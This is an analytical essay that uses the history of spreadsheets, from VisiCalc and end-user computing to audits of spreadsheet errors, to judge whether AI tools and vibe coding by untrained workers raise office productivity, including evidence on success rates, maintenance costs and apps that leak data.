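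If AI mainly creates busywork, people will keep spending time reading and checking the extra material for as long as their colleagues produce it. The number of reports and messages for each completed order will keep rising, much as the volume of work did in the firms Attewell surveyed. After five years of experience with AI, the firm will sell little more per hour than it did at the start.

Stopping the activity for a few months would not reliably show whether it was useful. Output rises at first whether a firm cancels useless reports or abandons a valuable redesign halfway through, because either way staff can go back to paying work. The difference appears later, when the firm that abandoned its redesign falls behind competitors that finished theirs.

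Rapid changes in AI complicate the comparison. Attewell's typists had to relearn their work each time their employer changed programs. If every new AI model makes last year's procedures obsolete, a firm could keep paying for sensible reorganisation and never reach the rising part of the curve. It would help to record how long each new procedure stays in use, as well as what it cost to introduce.

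Optimists can always ask for more time, so a firm should state in advance which work ought to take fewer hours, and by what date. An insurer might predict that within two years AI will halve the staff time needed to settle a claim, including time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. If the time falls and the insurer settles more claims or needs fewer staff, the investment has paid off. If the time falls but the same staff settle the same number of claims, the insurer should find out how they are using the time saved.

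## How did spreadsheets make computers useful to the people who used them?

Some users of office computers saw a benefit within minutes. From 1979, an accountant could enter a client's plan into an electronic spreadsheet, change the interest rate and see the new profit. Users reported saving enormous amounts of time, and spreadsheets became the standard example of software that was useful because people could build their own calculations with it. But hardly anyone measured how the time saved affected production, and many of the new calculations contained mistakes.

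### A queue of eight months or more

Before personal computers, a manager who wanted a new calculation usually had to ask the firm's data-processing department. Its programmers wrote mainly in COBOL, a language for handling business records, and had a long backlog of requests. *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) looked at how employees got around this backlog at APEX, a pseudonym for a multi-billion-dollar maker of information-processing products.

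APEX's time-sharing system let many employees work on one large computer from terminals. Most of the programs were in APL, a language in which a skilled person could write a calculation quickly, although it ran less efficiently than COBOL. In interviews with about 30 people who used the system, one APL programmer said that a user who went to the traditional department would wait at least eight months before anyone started on the request. Design and programming might then take years, and by the end the user would probably need something different.

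That estimate came from someone who competed with the department for work, and Rockart and Flannery cite no records to confirm it. But everyone they interviewed gave the department's slowness as a reason for using time-sharing.

Users knowingly paid significantly more to run a program on the time-sharing system because they could run it when they liked and change it without rejoining the queue. Their use of the system grew by almost 25% a year, while the company's total data-processing budget grew by 10%. By the time of the study, more than 3,000 people were spending well over $10 million a year on it, or probably more than $3,000 each.

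Rockart and Flannery called this "end-user computing", which usually means that the people who need a result build the program or calculation themselves. But from early data on seven companies, they estimated that 70% to 80% of users only ran programs that others had written. About 10% wrote their own. The rest were in effect programmers, such as "financial analysts" who had become the local APL experts, or professional support staff.

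According to one manager, people at APEX had done their own programming when APL was new, but gradually handed it over to colleagues who were better at it. Some of these colleagues now spent more than 80% of their time writing programs. They sat nearby and understood the department's business, so they were quicker and more helpful than the COBOL programmers, but users still had to explain their calculations to them.

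The local experts seldom wrote down how their programs worked. One person had built a model that divided the company's sales plan into regional targets, and was the only one who maintained it. Other programs turned those regional targets into the targets that determined salespeople's bonuses. If any of the APL programs had failed, the sales force would have had no targets.

### How VisiCalc worked

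Computers could already print tables that looked like an accountant's ledger. With this older method, called the batch spreadsheet, the user submitted all the data at once and waited for the output. According to *Batch Spreadsheet for C Programmers* (2012), Richard Mattessich produced such a table in 1964 from a model of a business budget. The user supplied only the figures. The rules for combining them were in a separate program, so anyone who wanted to treat a cost differently had to change that program.

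Dan Bricklin had the idea for an interactive spreadsheet in 1978, as a student at Harvard Business School. Steven Levy (1984) tells the story in the *Harper's* article *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*. Bricklin's class used paper ledger sheets to work out the financial effects of one company buying another. If one monthly expense changed, the students had to recalculate everything that depended on it. Bricklin and a programmer friend, Bob Frankston, released VisiCalc, short for "visible calculation", for the Apple II personal computer in late 1979.

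Bricklin had designed word processors. In Campbell-Kelly and Ceruzzi's *An Interview with Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston* (2004), he recalled that employers in typesetting paid people by the keystroke, so a good program needed as few keystrokes as possible. It also had to make sense to people who were under pressure or had little training. Frankston, too, had long cared more about whether people could use a computer than about how efficiently it ran.

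A spreadsheet is a grid of cells with lettered columns and numbered rows, so B3 is the third cell in column B. A cell can hold text, a number or a formula that uses the values of other cells, according to Winograd's *The Spreadsheet* (1996). When the user changes one cell, the program recalculates every cell that depends on it. *Excel as a Turing-complete Functional Programming Environment* (2023) explains that labels such as B3 save the user the tedious work of naming each quantity.

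Suppose the owner of a small firm is considering a $100,000 loan to make a new product. Each unit would sell for $20 more than it costs in materials and labour.

| Cell | Meaning | What the owner types | Value at 15% | Value at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Loan | 100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| B2 | Interest rate | 15%, then 18% | 15% | 18% |
| B3 | Yearly interest | B1 × B2 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
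| B4 | Other fixed costs | 45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| B5 | Total fixed costs | B3 + B4 | $60,000 | $63,000 |
| B6 | Margin per unit | 20 | $20 | $20 |
| B7 | Units needed to break even | B5 ÷ B6 | 3,000 | 3,150 |
| B8 | Expected sales in units | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| B9 | Profit | B8 × B6 − B5 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |

The owner changes only B2, and the program updates the interest, the fixed costs, the break-even point and the profit. A rise of three percentage points turns a small profit into a small loss. On paper, somebody would have to erase and rework four numbers, or 48 in a plan with a column for each month of the year.

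### Doing without the programmer

Winograd writes that earlier financial programs had an almost unbridgeable separation between the program and the data, and therefore between the programmer and the accountant. A spreadsheet keeps the formulas and figures in the same grid, where the accountant can change either.

This matters most when the first version of a calculation is wrong. After seeing the break-even point of 3,000 units, the owner in the example might remember that the sales staff earn a commission of $1 per unit. Changing the margin in B6 from $20 to $19 raises the break-even point to 3,158. A manager who relied on a data-processing department would have noticed the omission only after getting the printout. If each correction then had to wait eight months in the queue, three corrections would take two years.

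The designers of management information systems had asked managers to specify in advance what they needed, but Haigh found that managers could not do this. Spreadsheet users could start with a rough calculation and look at the result to see what was missing.

Later spreadsheets brought back some programming. Lotus 1-2-3, which Mitch Kapor's company released in 1983, let users write macros, short programs that repeat keystrokes and can follow simple rules. Winograd says local experts with a background in finance wrote macros for their colleagues. Levy found people passing around templates, ready-made spreadsheets that need only new figures. This resembles what happened at APEX, except that a colleague who received a template could usually change it without learning a programming language.

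Some people used a spreadsheet without calculating anything. Bricklin's mother, a middle-school principal, kept track of students in one for a couple of years before she realised it could do sums, as Goldstein reports in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* for the US broadcaster NPR. Spreadsheet sales therefore overstate the number of people who built their own calculations.

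### Twenty hours reduced to fifteen minutes

Levy interviewed people who had used spreadsheets for two or three years. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, had 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. A client might ask what would happen to a billing procedure if interest rates rose from 15% to 18%. Before he used a spreadsheet, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet with a hand calculator, and an employee then checked each figure. "I would work for twenty hours," he said. "With a spreadsheet, it takes me 15 minutes."

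This made reworking a sheet 80 times faster, but Jackson still had to meet clients, collect their figures and build the first version. The spreadsheet would have let him serve nearly twice as many clients if reworking sheets had taken half his week, but only about 11% more if it had taken a tenth.

At Connecticut Mutual, a life insurance company, the chief financial officer wanted information that his experts were struggling to provide. He took an Apple computer and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he showed the experts how he had got the information. The following week, they all came to learn VisiCalc. Levy heard this from Theodore Stein, an assistant vice president in the data-processing department. That department had more to lose than most from spreadsheets, but Stein was also an enthusiast who described his own use as "almost an obsession".

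Other users found things they would not have looked for on paper. Dick York, a property investor in California, was negotiating a lease for a monthly rent plus a share of his profits. His spreadsheet showed that beyond a certain point, a higher rent would reduce his total payment. The landlord had no spreadsheet and did not know this. York's gain came at the landlord's expense, so the discovery added nothing to production.

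Sisson gives a better example of useful production in *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing*, written in the mid-1980s. A steel company could not explain why its profits varied from month to month. It reported costs and profits only by product line, and one line made up 60% of its business. A cost analyst who had worked in the sales department knew this was too coarse. The analyst used a terminal, an easy programming language and the company's invoice and cost data to work out the profitability of individual products within a few days. The results explained the variations and showed where to cut costs. Sisson, who ran a consulting firm that had worked with the company, does not say how much it saved.

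Customers did not always benefit from the time saved. Ezra Gottheil, a product designer at Lotus, told Levy about an accountant who received a rush job and finished it on a spreadsheet within an hour or two. The accountant left it on the desk for two days before sending it to the client, who praised the accountant for working overtime.

### How much of the gain did anyone measure?

Changes in employment might provide firmer evidence. Goldstein says that spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but the number of accountants rose because clients asked them to do more. Once a calculation took seconds, clients could ask what would happen if they hired more staff, lowered a price or borrowed more money.

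Goldstein gives no figures for either change. Even exact job counts wouldn't show whether spreadsheets were the cause, because firms were also buying other software to process bills and payrolls, and a growing economy needs more accountants anyway. The counts from before and after VisiCalc are also hard to compare because jobs were officially reclassified in 1982, less than three years after it appeared.

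If Goldstein is right, the rise in accounting jobs would still be a more encouraging sign than a rise in the number of reports inside a firm. Clients had to pay for the extra advice, so they presumably thought it was worth having. But replacing clerks with accountants cuts a firm's wage bill by less than it cuts its staff, because accountants are paid more. Suppose an office has eight clerks and two accountants, and pays each accountant twice as much as a clerk. If it changes to three clerks and four accountants, its staff falls by 30% but its wage bill by only 8%. Attewell thought firms had spent much of what they gained by automating routine jobs on hiring better-paid people.

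Attewell reviewed studies of whole industries and of individual firms and found none that showed a substantial effect of information technology on productivity. Later research by Brynjolfsson and Hitt found large benefits from computers but did not separate spreadsheets from everything else. Pentland's study of tax auditors came closest to a direct measurement, but it found no time savings. Almost none of the productivity gain that people credit to spreadsheets has therefore been measured, and the case for it rests on users' accounts and on sales.

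Sales are better evidence of usefulness for spreadsheets than for most office computing. The economist Timothy Bresnahan estimated the value of mainframes, the large computers that data-processing departments ran, from the way financial firms bought more computing as its price fell. He concluded that mainframes were worth at least 1.5 to 2 times what the firms had spent on them. Attewell objected that this estimate assumes buyers know what a computer will do for them, when they may only hope it will be useful.

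The objection is weaker when the buyer is also the user. Someone who bought a spreadsheet for a one-person business would soon know whether it was worth the money, while a large company that bought hundreds might never find out. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant who became VisiCalc's first registered owner, had tried an early version in a computer shop. Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, for over $250 million. A personal computer cost about $3,000 and Lotus 1-2-3 about $500. An accountant whose time was worth $25 an hour would recover the total of about $3,500 by saving 140 hours, or about seven jobs like Jackson's.

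### Scenarios that did not improve decisions

According to Levy, users most enjoyed asking "what if?" They could try dozens of prices, loans or staffing levels and see the result of each. An experiment by Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) suggests that this may not lead to better decisions.

*What-if analysis and the illusion of control* describes how people scheduled production in a simulated business. What-if analysis improved the performance of about half of them and made the rest do worse. All but one believed that it had helped, and people kept believing this even after seeing results that showed they did worse with it. Davis and colleagues thought that trying out options gives people an illusion of control, and warned that overconfident users might keep using a tool that harms their decisions.

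People in an experiment have less at stake than managers and usually know less about the business. Scheduling by trial and error may also be harder than choosing a loan that way. But the experiment is a good reason to doubt the judgment of the satisfied users in Levy's article, most of whom could not compare their decisions with those they would have made on paper. The tax auditors who felt more effective and the programmers who wrongly thought AI had made them faster had the same difficulty.

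A spreadsheet can test only the relationships that somebody has put into it. Levy gives the example of a manufacturer considering a 5% price rise. If a sound study shows that sales would fall by 6%, revenue would fall by about 1% (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987). A manager who wants to impress lenders might instead assume that sales would fall by only 1%, and revenue would appear to rise by about 4% (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04). Trying twenty prices would not reveal the problem, because all twenty results would depend on the same assumption.

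The formulas were also easy to overlook. Kapor told Levy that people who looked at the final results could not know the rules behind them unless somebody explained. He knew of a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets and had built a model to correct for this. If applicants know about the correction, they have a reason to exaggerate further, and both sides do more analysis to reach the same decision.

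Easy calculation also raised expectations. Frankston said that people who would once have taken a guess "now feel obligated to run the numbers". Executives who had accepted quarterly figures could get them weekly or daily. Junior analysts could produce 50-page reports with charts, without help from a secretary or the data-processing department. Attewell saw managers reworking spreadsheet models much as other employees polished their memos. Some of this analysis must have prevented bad decisions, but a firm gains nothing from daily figures if its managers still make decisions only once a quarter.

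Frankston also noticed that people could use figures to win arguments unfairly, because someone with only a vague doubt finds it hard to object to a number. Levy retells a story from a book on computers and management about a restaurant owner named Maxwell, who ran 15 scenarios for a costly renovation. Even in the best case, he would earn only slightly more than if he left the business and put his money in a money market fund. He cancelled the renovation but kept the restaurant because he loved the work. Levy doubted that a corporate executive would dare to ignore such a result.

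### Mistakes in almost every large spreadsheet

If the owner in the loan example had calculated profit in B9 by subtracting B4 instead of B5, the spreadsheet would have left out the interest and shown a profit of $17,000 instead of $2,000. It would also have shown the same profit at 18% as at 15%, which an attentive owner might notice. In a spreadsheet with thousands of formulas, such a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

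Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, combined several audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The auditors found errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets. Where they counted formulas, 5.2% were wrong. In one set of 23 spreadsheets, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only errors that changed an important result by at least 5%, and still found them in 91%.

Even careful people will make some mistakes in a large spreadsheet. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the probability of at least one error as:

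1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the proportion of formulas that are wrong and *n* is the number of different formulas. If one formula in 100 is wrong, a spreadsheet with four formulas, like the loan example, has about a 4% chance of containing an error. With 300 formulas, the chance is 95%. The calculation assumes that each formula is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of whether the others are.

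The audits may exaggerate the problem, because firms are more likely to have a spreadsheet audited if they already suspect it has errors. They may also understate it, since auditors miss some errors. The audits in an earlier count by Panko, which appears in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of the older audits in that count used methods unlikely to catch most errors. The most recent ones generally used better methods and found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

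An error matters only if it changes something that people rely on. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and asked the people who had built them to confirm each suspected mistake. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117, of which 47 had no effect on the results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but the right cell contained the same number. Of the 66 errors whose effect could be expressed as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10%. But the largest error was over $100 million.

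Volunteers supplied these spreadsheets, and the researchers asked for ones that their builders understood well, so the sample may have been better than average. The quality of a spreadsheet had little to do with how serious the consequences of an error would be. One of the best scheduled doctors and nurses, and a mistake in it would have been obvious and easy to fix. A financial firm used much worse spreadsheets to calculate tax bills that ran into billions of dollars.

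People can also catch a wrong figure before acting on it. *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, 2005) reports on interviews with 45 executives, managers and analysts, all but one of whom had come across spreadsheet errors. Most could describe a resulting loss or bad decision, but some thought an experienced manager would notice any serious mistake. Almost all relied on a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seemed reasonable. In one organisation, a formula that pointed to a blank cell left out several million dollars, and the error went unnoticed through many such checks. An analyst found it by luck on the night of the board presentation.

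At least eight of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed said that important spreadsheets were sometimes checked less than ordinary ones. Executives did urgent analyses alone, deadlines left no time for review, or the subject was so confidential that few colleagues could see the file.

Professional programmers make mistakes about as often as spreadsheet users. Panko and Ordway cite four large studies of commercial software in which 1.5% to 2.6% of lines were faulty, close to the rate in some of the spreadsheet audits. But programmers expect to make mistakes and test for them. When Panko asked 862 finance professionals and company officers about spreadsheets that were important to their financial reports, 44% said their firm tested fewer than a tenth of them. Only 16% said it tested nearly all, and many of those who reported testing probably meant that somebody had looked the spreadsheet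 over. People who avoided the data-processing department therefore saved time partly by skipping the testing and documentation that programmers would have done.

Some spreadsheet errors were very expensive. Levy cites a 1984 newspaper report that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after a faulty spreadsheet caused it to lose millions of dollars on an acquisition. Goldstein reports that one faulty spreadsheet formula contributed to a $6 billion trading loss at the bank J.P. Morgan. Such cases attract attention because they are unusual, and a bad formula is seldom the only cause.

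The case Panko and Ordway describe in most detail is a fraud by John Rusnak, a currency trader at the US bank Allfirst, who began losing money around 1997 and hid losses that eventually reached $691 million. Bank staff should have independently gathered the figures used to calculate each trader's risk, but Rusnak persuaded them to take the figures from his own computer, where he had altered them. He was able to falsify the calculation for years because he had the same kind of control over it that had let Connecticut Mutual's finance chief get an answer over a weekend.

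### User control, cheap computers or the right task?

To become more productive, accountants needed useful software as well as a cheap computer. One accountant, Sneider, bought an Apple in 1978 but could not make it useful in his business until he saw VisiCalc. His computer and clients stayed the same, so the program made the difference. Winograd credits Lotus 1-2-3 with moving small computers from the desks of hobbyists and students into ordinary businesses.

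People also wanted control over their calculations before they could buy a cheap computer. The users at APEX paid extra for it on a mainframe, and the steel company's analyst worked at a terminal. But it was hard to control calculations in APL, and most users left the programming to others. With VisiCalc, someone who knew only how to fill in a ledger could control their own calculations.

Cheap computers help explain why so many people benefited. APEX was probably spending more than $3,000 a year on each time-sharing user. By 1984 a computer and a copy of VisiCalc had a one-time cost of less than $3,200. A department could afford that from its own budget, and so could an accountant like Jackson, whose clients were too small to have a data-processing department.

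But cheap computers that people controlled themselves did not help with every kind of work. Laptops saved the tax auditors no measurable time, and writers did not produce better documents with word processors. Both groups spent much of their time on work that computers of the period could not speed up, such as examining a taxpayer's affairs or deciding what to say.

Financial planning suited the computer unusually well. Accountants already used a grid, so they understood the screen immediately. A plan had a few assumptions and many results that depended on them, and people wanted to change the assumptions repeatedly. The slow step was arithmetic, which a computer does almost instantly and without mistakes. Jackson's employee no longer had to check every sum, although somebody still needed to check the formulas.

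Whether people gained from a spreadsheet therefore seems to have depended mostly on whether they had a task that suited it. The gain came so quickly because users controlled the work themselves and didn't have to explain it to a programmer. These two causes are hard to separate, since the grid of formulas both suited accountants' work and let them do it themselves. This judgement also depends on comparing a few cases, because nobody ran an experiment that gave some accountants a spreadsheet and others a programmer who could start at once.

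Spreadsheet users could write their own formulas, but they still had to get the data. An accountant with a client's figures on paper could type them in. Managers in a large company often needed records from its central computer, and at APEX many users retyped data because they had trouble accessing the original files. Sisson warned in the mid-1980s that a personal computer with no connection to the central computer's files might be of little use for such work. The steel company's analyst could explain its profits only because the company had also given the analyst its invoices.

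## Do AI tools let workers build what they need, as spreadsheets did?

Someone with the same invoices could now describe the calculation in plain English and have AI write the program. This comes close to what VisiCalc did for accountants. It works best for people who understand the task and use the result themselves. The comparison is weaker once colleagues or customers depend on the program, and it gives little reason for optimism about AI-written reports.

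### A report for colleagues and a tool for oneself

Suppose a sales administrator at a wholesaler uses AI for two jobs. One is the monthly report on deliveries, which ends up padded like the memo. AI saves the administrator 90 minutes of writing, but ten managers spend a combined two extra hours reading the longer version.

The administrator also spends three hours a month checking delivery companies' invoices against the agreed rates. Using AI, the administrator spends six hours building and testing a small program that compares them, which cuts the monthly job to half an hour. The administrator recovers the six hours during the third month and saves a net 24 hours over the first year. If the program had been slower than checking by hand, the administrator would have lost the six hours and could have gone back to the old method.

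Accountants who built plans in VisiCalc also used them, so they lost time themselves if the plans were poor. With a padded report, the managers who receive it lose the time instead of the author. The history of spreadsheets therefore supports optimism mainly about AI tools that let workers build things for their own use.

But the program can also harm others besides the administrator. If it misses a fuel surcharge, the wholesaler may pay too much. If five colleagues start using it, they depend on rules they did not write, much as APEX's sales force depended on programs that few people understood. A private tool can therefore start to cause the same trouble as a bad report once others rely on it, even if its code stays the same.

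### When private programs have no size limit

In February 2026, Dan Davies noticed that a growing number of his friends were becoming evangelists for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He found it hard to keep doubting that language models would have their killer app. Early users were spending money on coding agents and building their own applications.

He also expected them to bring back an old problem on a larger scale. IT departments want one secure, consistent set of data, but employees want quick answers, and opening Excel is easier than arranging a meeting with the people who run the central system. A large bank may therefore end up tracking complicated risks in a spreadsheet on somebody's desktop.

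Size has so far limited this, because a big enough spreadsheet becomes unmanageable and its owner has to ask the IT department for a proper system. With a coding agent, the owner could keep extending a private program well beyond that point. Davies imagines firms trying to pass off 200 such programs as one system.

Suppose 20 of those programs each hold a copy of a customer's address. When the customer moves, staff have to correct all 20. If they correct only 15, the other five will keep producing wrong labels and invoices. Each program may have saved its builder time, but the firm may lose more time sorting out the contradictions. Davies thinks other AI tools might help join the programs together, and wonders whether AI can fix the problems it creates, and do so at a reasonable cost.

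In *CROSSPOST*, his introduction to the essay, the economist Brad DeLong writes that the problem is about work more than AI. He says serious professionals could tinker in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild, check and take responsibility for anything public. He calls the alternative "Excel-slop": undocumented workbooks full of unexplained numbers, made by people who did not expect to answer for mistakes. He cites as a warning Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt and economic growth, in which other economists later found a spreadsheet error.

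DeLong makes the old rule sound more widely followed than it was, because many people in Panko's survey said their firms tested few of even their important spreadsheets. The rule still makes sense for AI-built programs, since it lets people experiment freely until somebody else relies on the result.

### Who builds software without training

"Vibe coding" means describing a program to AI, running the result and asking for changes, usually without studying the code. The number of untrained people doing this at work is uncertain but growing fast. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were "knowledge workers" rather than developers.

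Not all workers who use AI tools build software with them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of what the company's business staff did with Codex. OpenAI employees have unusually good access to AI tools and plenty of expert colleagues. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which used OpenAI's records, found that far fewer people outside the company used agents than used ChatGPT.

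*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026, including 54 with no formal programming training or professional experience. Of those 54, 65% vibe coded as a hobby or for creative projects and 28% did it for work. About half had written small scripts or automated a task, 31% had analysed data, and 17% had built something for production use at work. The researchers recruited people who were already vibe coding, so the survey cannot show how common vibe coding is among office workers.

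*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a work project that may be typical. A woman who was not a programmer wanted an app to help her and her colleagues manage school trips. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's AI build the app, tested it and worked through the bugs. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without an expert's help.

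Many tools that workers build with AI seem to remain in use for at least a few months. In *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, Gillespie (2026) describes a survey of 818 US workers who had built or deployed a working tool with AI in the previous year. About 280 had no formal programming background, and 54% of these said that most or all of their tools were still in use. But the survey left out everyone who gave up before producing a working tool. It also came from Zapier, which sells software for connecting such tools to other programs.

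### How often the software works

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the most data on success and failure. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used an AI model to infer each user's occupation from the transcripts where possible, and to judge whether users had achieved what they set out to do. In sessions that produced code, people outside software-related jobs succeeded at least partly 88% of the time, compared with 89% for people in those jobs. When Anthropic also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, the rates were 29% and 34%.

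These users had chosen a tool aimed at programmers, so they may know more about computers than most people in their occupations. Anthropic also could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards.

Untrained users probably do better now than in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions an untrained user who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI without understanding them. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months. Better models are a likely reason, although by the end people were also using Claude Code more for writing and data analysis.

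Applications built by the newest models still need some fixing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports how well nine recent models built web applications from short descriptions. On average, 86% to 92% of the functions tested in each application worked. As with errors in spreadsheet formulas, the chances multiply, so an application with ten functions that each have a 90% chance of working has only a 35% chance of working completely. The test also provided a prepared computing environment and did not measure security or maintenance.

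### The bill for maintenance

Malo and colleagues list the costs a firm should add up before it builds a program instead of buying one. In simplified form:

cost of building = writing + checking + moving data + running and maintenance + expected cost of failures

Suppose the administrator's firm could subscribe to an invoice-checking service that costs $200 to set up and $50 a month, or $1,400 over two years. The administrator's time costs $50 an hour, so the six hours spent building and testing the program cost $300. If the program then needs 15 minutes of maintenance a month, the total over two years is $600, much less than the subscription. But if the delivery companies keep changing their invoices and the program needs an hour a month, the total rises to $1,500, which is $100 more than subscribing.

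A serious failure could matter more than either. If the home-made program is 10 percentage points more likely than the service to cause a $10,000 overpayment, the expected cost of building rises by $1,000.

Workers find out within hours how much effort a first version takes, but the later work may fall to someone else. At the company Ranganathan and Ye observed, engineers finished and corrected code that designers and product managers had started with AI. Slater-Robins (2026) warns in *The new shadow IT* that employees can build an application in an afternoon without IT's approval, and that security reviews and maintenance have not necessarily kept pace.

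*Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) reports research by the software company Appian, which found that IT leaders were quickly using up their budgets to support AI-built applications. Appian sells firms another way to build applications, so its research is weaker evidence than the Berkeley researchers' observations. Malo and colleagues also cite a study of programming projects in which AI sped up development at first but left the code permanently more complicated.

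### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Accountants who adopted VisiCalc already knew how a financial plan should work, and the same kind of knowledge seems to help people who build with AI. Anthropic's model also rated how well users understood the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who had never programmed in Python would count as an expert after specifying exactly how two sets of accounts should match and spotting a case the program got wrong.

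Novices reached the stricter standard of success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Still, Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who found an invalid calculation in AI-written code that had passed its numerical tests. Someone without that training would probably have missed it.

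People are less reliable at checking AI work that they could not have done themselves. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight AI analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. The participants read a plain-English account of the methods and results but could not see the code. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

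Even so, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Most did not notice that the AI had ignored seasonal effects, which are basic knowledge in marketing, when it explained sudden peaks in sales. In another task, the AI was supposed to consider prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. When Virk and Liu gave other participants an answer to the same task in clearly separated steps, eight out of nine noticed.

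The samples were very small, and the AI was an older model, Llama 3.1. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but Feigh warns that people may check less carefully when they seldom find any.

### Following the steps and repeating them

Far more people can read a spreadsheet than read code. A formula is no simpler than the equivalent line of a program, but office workers have used spreadsheets for decades, and the grid shows every intermediate value. The owner in the loan example can see the yearly interest in one cell and the total fixed costs in another. If AI writes the calculation in Python or JavaScript, as it often does, the owner might see only the final profit.

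This matters most when several people have to trust a result. In corporate finance, buyers and lenders may check a model cell by cell before they agree to a deal. An employee who needs this scrutiny can ask AI for a spreadsheet instead of a program, or have the program display each step. Neither guarantees that anyone will find the errors, since the spreadsheets in which auditors found so many mistakes were also readable.

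Looking over the results may also be an unreliable check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes mixed findings from studies of people who program for their own needs. Some found that inspecting data by eye worked, while others found it made people overconfident in wrong results.

Untrained builders know that AI's code may be faulty. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, they rated its quality about the same as professionals did. But they were more likely to give up on fixing code they could not understand, and theirs was the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked. People who also wrote code without AI checked more often. After the researchers accounted for that and for experience with vibe coding, professionals were not clearly more likely to check, which suggests that checking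 depends more on practice than on job title.

A spreadsheet gives the same answer whenever someone enters the same figures, but a chatbot may not. In *Looking for AI use-cases* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that language models are probabilistic and good at producing things that look right, but that looking right is not always enough. If the owner asked a chatbot for the break-even point on two days, it might give 3,000 units the first time and 3,050 the second.

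Having AI write a program avoids most of this problem, because the finished program doesn't have to use AI when it runs. The administrator's program will apply the same rates to the same invoice every month. It will also repeat any mistake, but a consistent mistake is easier to trace and only has to be corrected once. Tools that use AI when they run are an exception, and 37% of the untrained builders in Zapier's survey had made chatbots or assistants.

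### Mistakes that other people pay for

Of those untrained builders, 56% were making something that customers or the public would see, so a failure may harm people who had no part in building it.

According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, researchers at the security firm RedAccess reported in May 2026 that, among thousands of web applications made with popular AI tools, more than 5,000 had essentially no security. Close to 2,000 of these appeared to expose private data to anyone with the right web address. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) wrongly gives the figure of more than 5,000 as the number that exposed sensitive data.

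eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* reports that the material included patients' conversations and staff schedules. The companies behind the tools disputed parts of the findings. Replit's chief executive said that users can choose whether their apps are public. That is a fair point about apps people meant to publish, but someone without training may not realise that making an app public can also make its data public. The researchers could examine only apps they could find online, so their figures do not show what share of all AI-built software leaks data.

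Spreadsheet users have always been able to leak data too. Davies says marketing departments often email customers' details to an outside agency they want to try. But a spreadsheet on a laptop normally stays there until somebody sends it, whereas anyone can open an unprotected web app as soon as it goes online.

### Is anyone still waiting for a programmer?

VisiCalc appealed to people partly because it spared them a long wait for the data-processing department. Today's office workers already have Excel, and Evans says a typical big company also uses hundreds of specialised applications, many of which do jobs that could be done in a spreadsheet. The unmet need may therefore be mostly for tools to handle tasks too small or unusual for a software company to bother with, such as organising one school's trips.

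Some of that need is real. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, the typical untrained builder strongly agreed that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise, while the typical professional was neutral. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Professional programmers may have built much of this software, and the survey did not establish how much money the organisations saved or how well the replacements worked.

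National figures do not yet show firms switching from buying to building. Software that US firms made for themselves fell from 14.0% of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. However, statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would miss a program that a sales administrator built in six hours.

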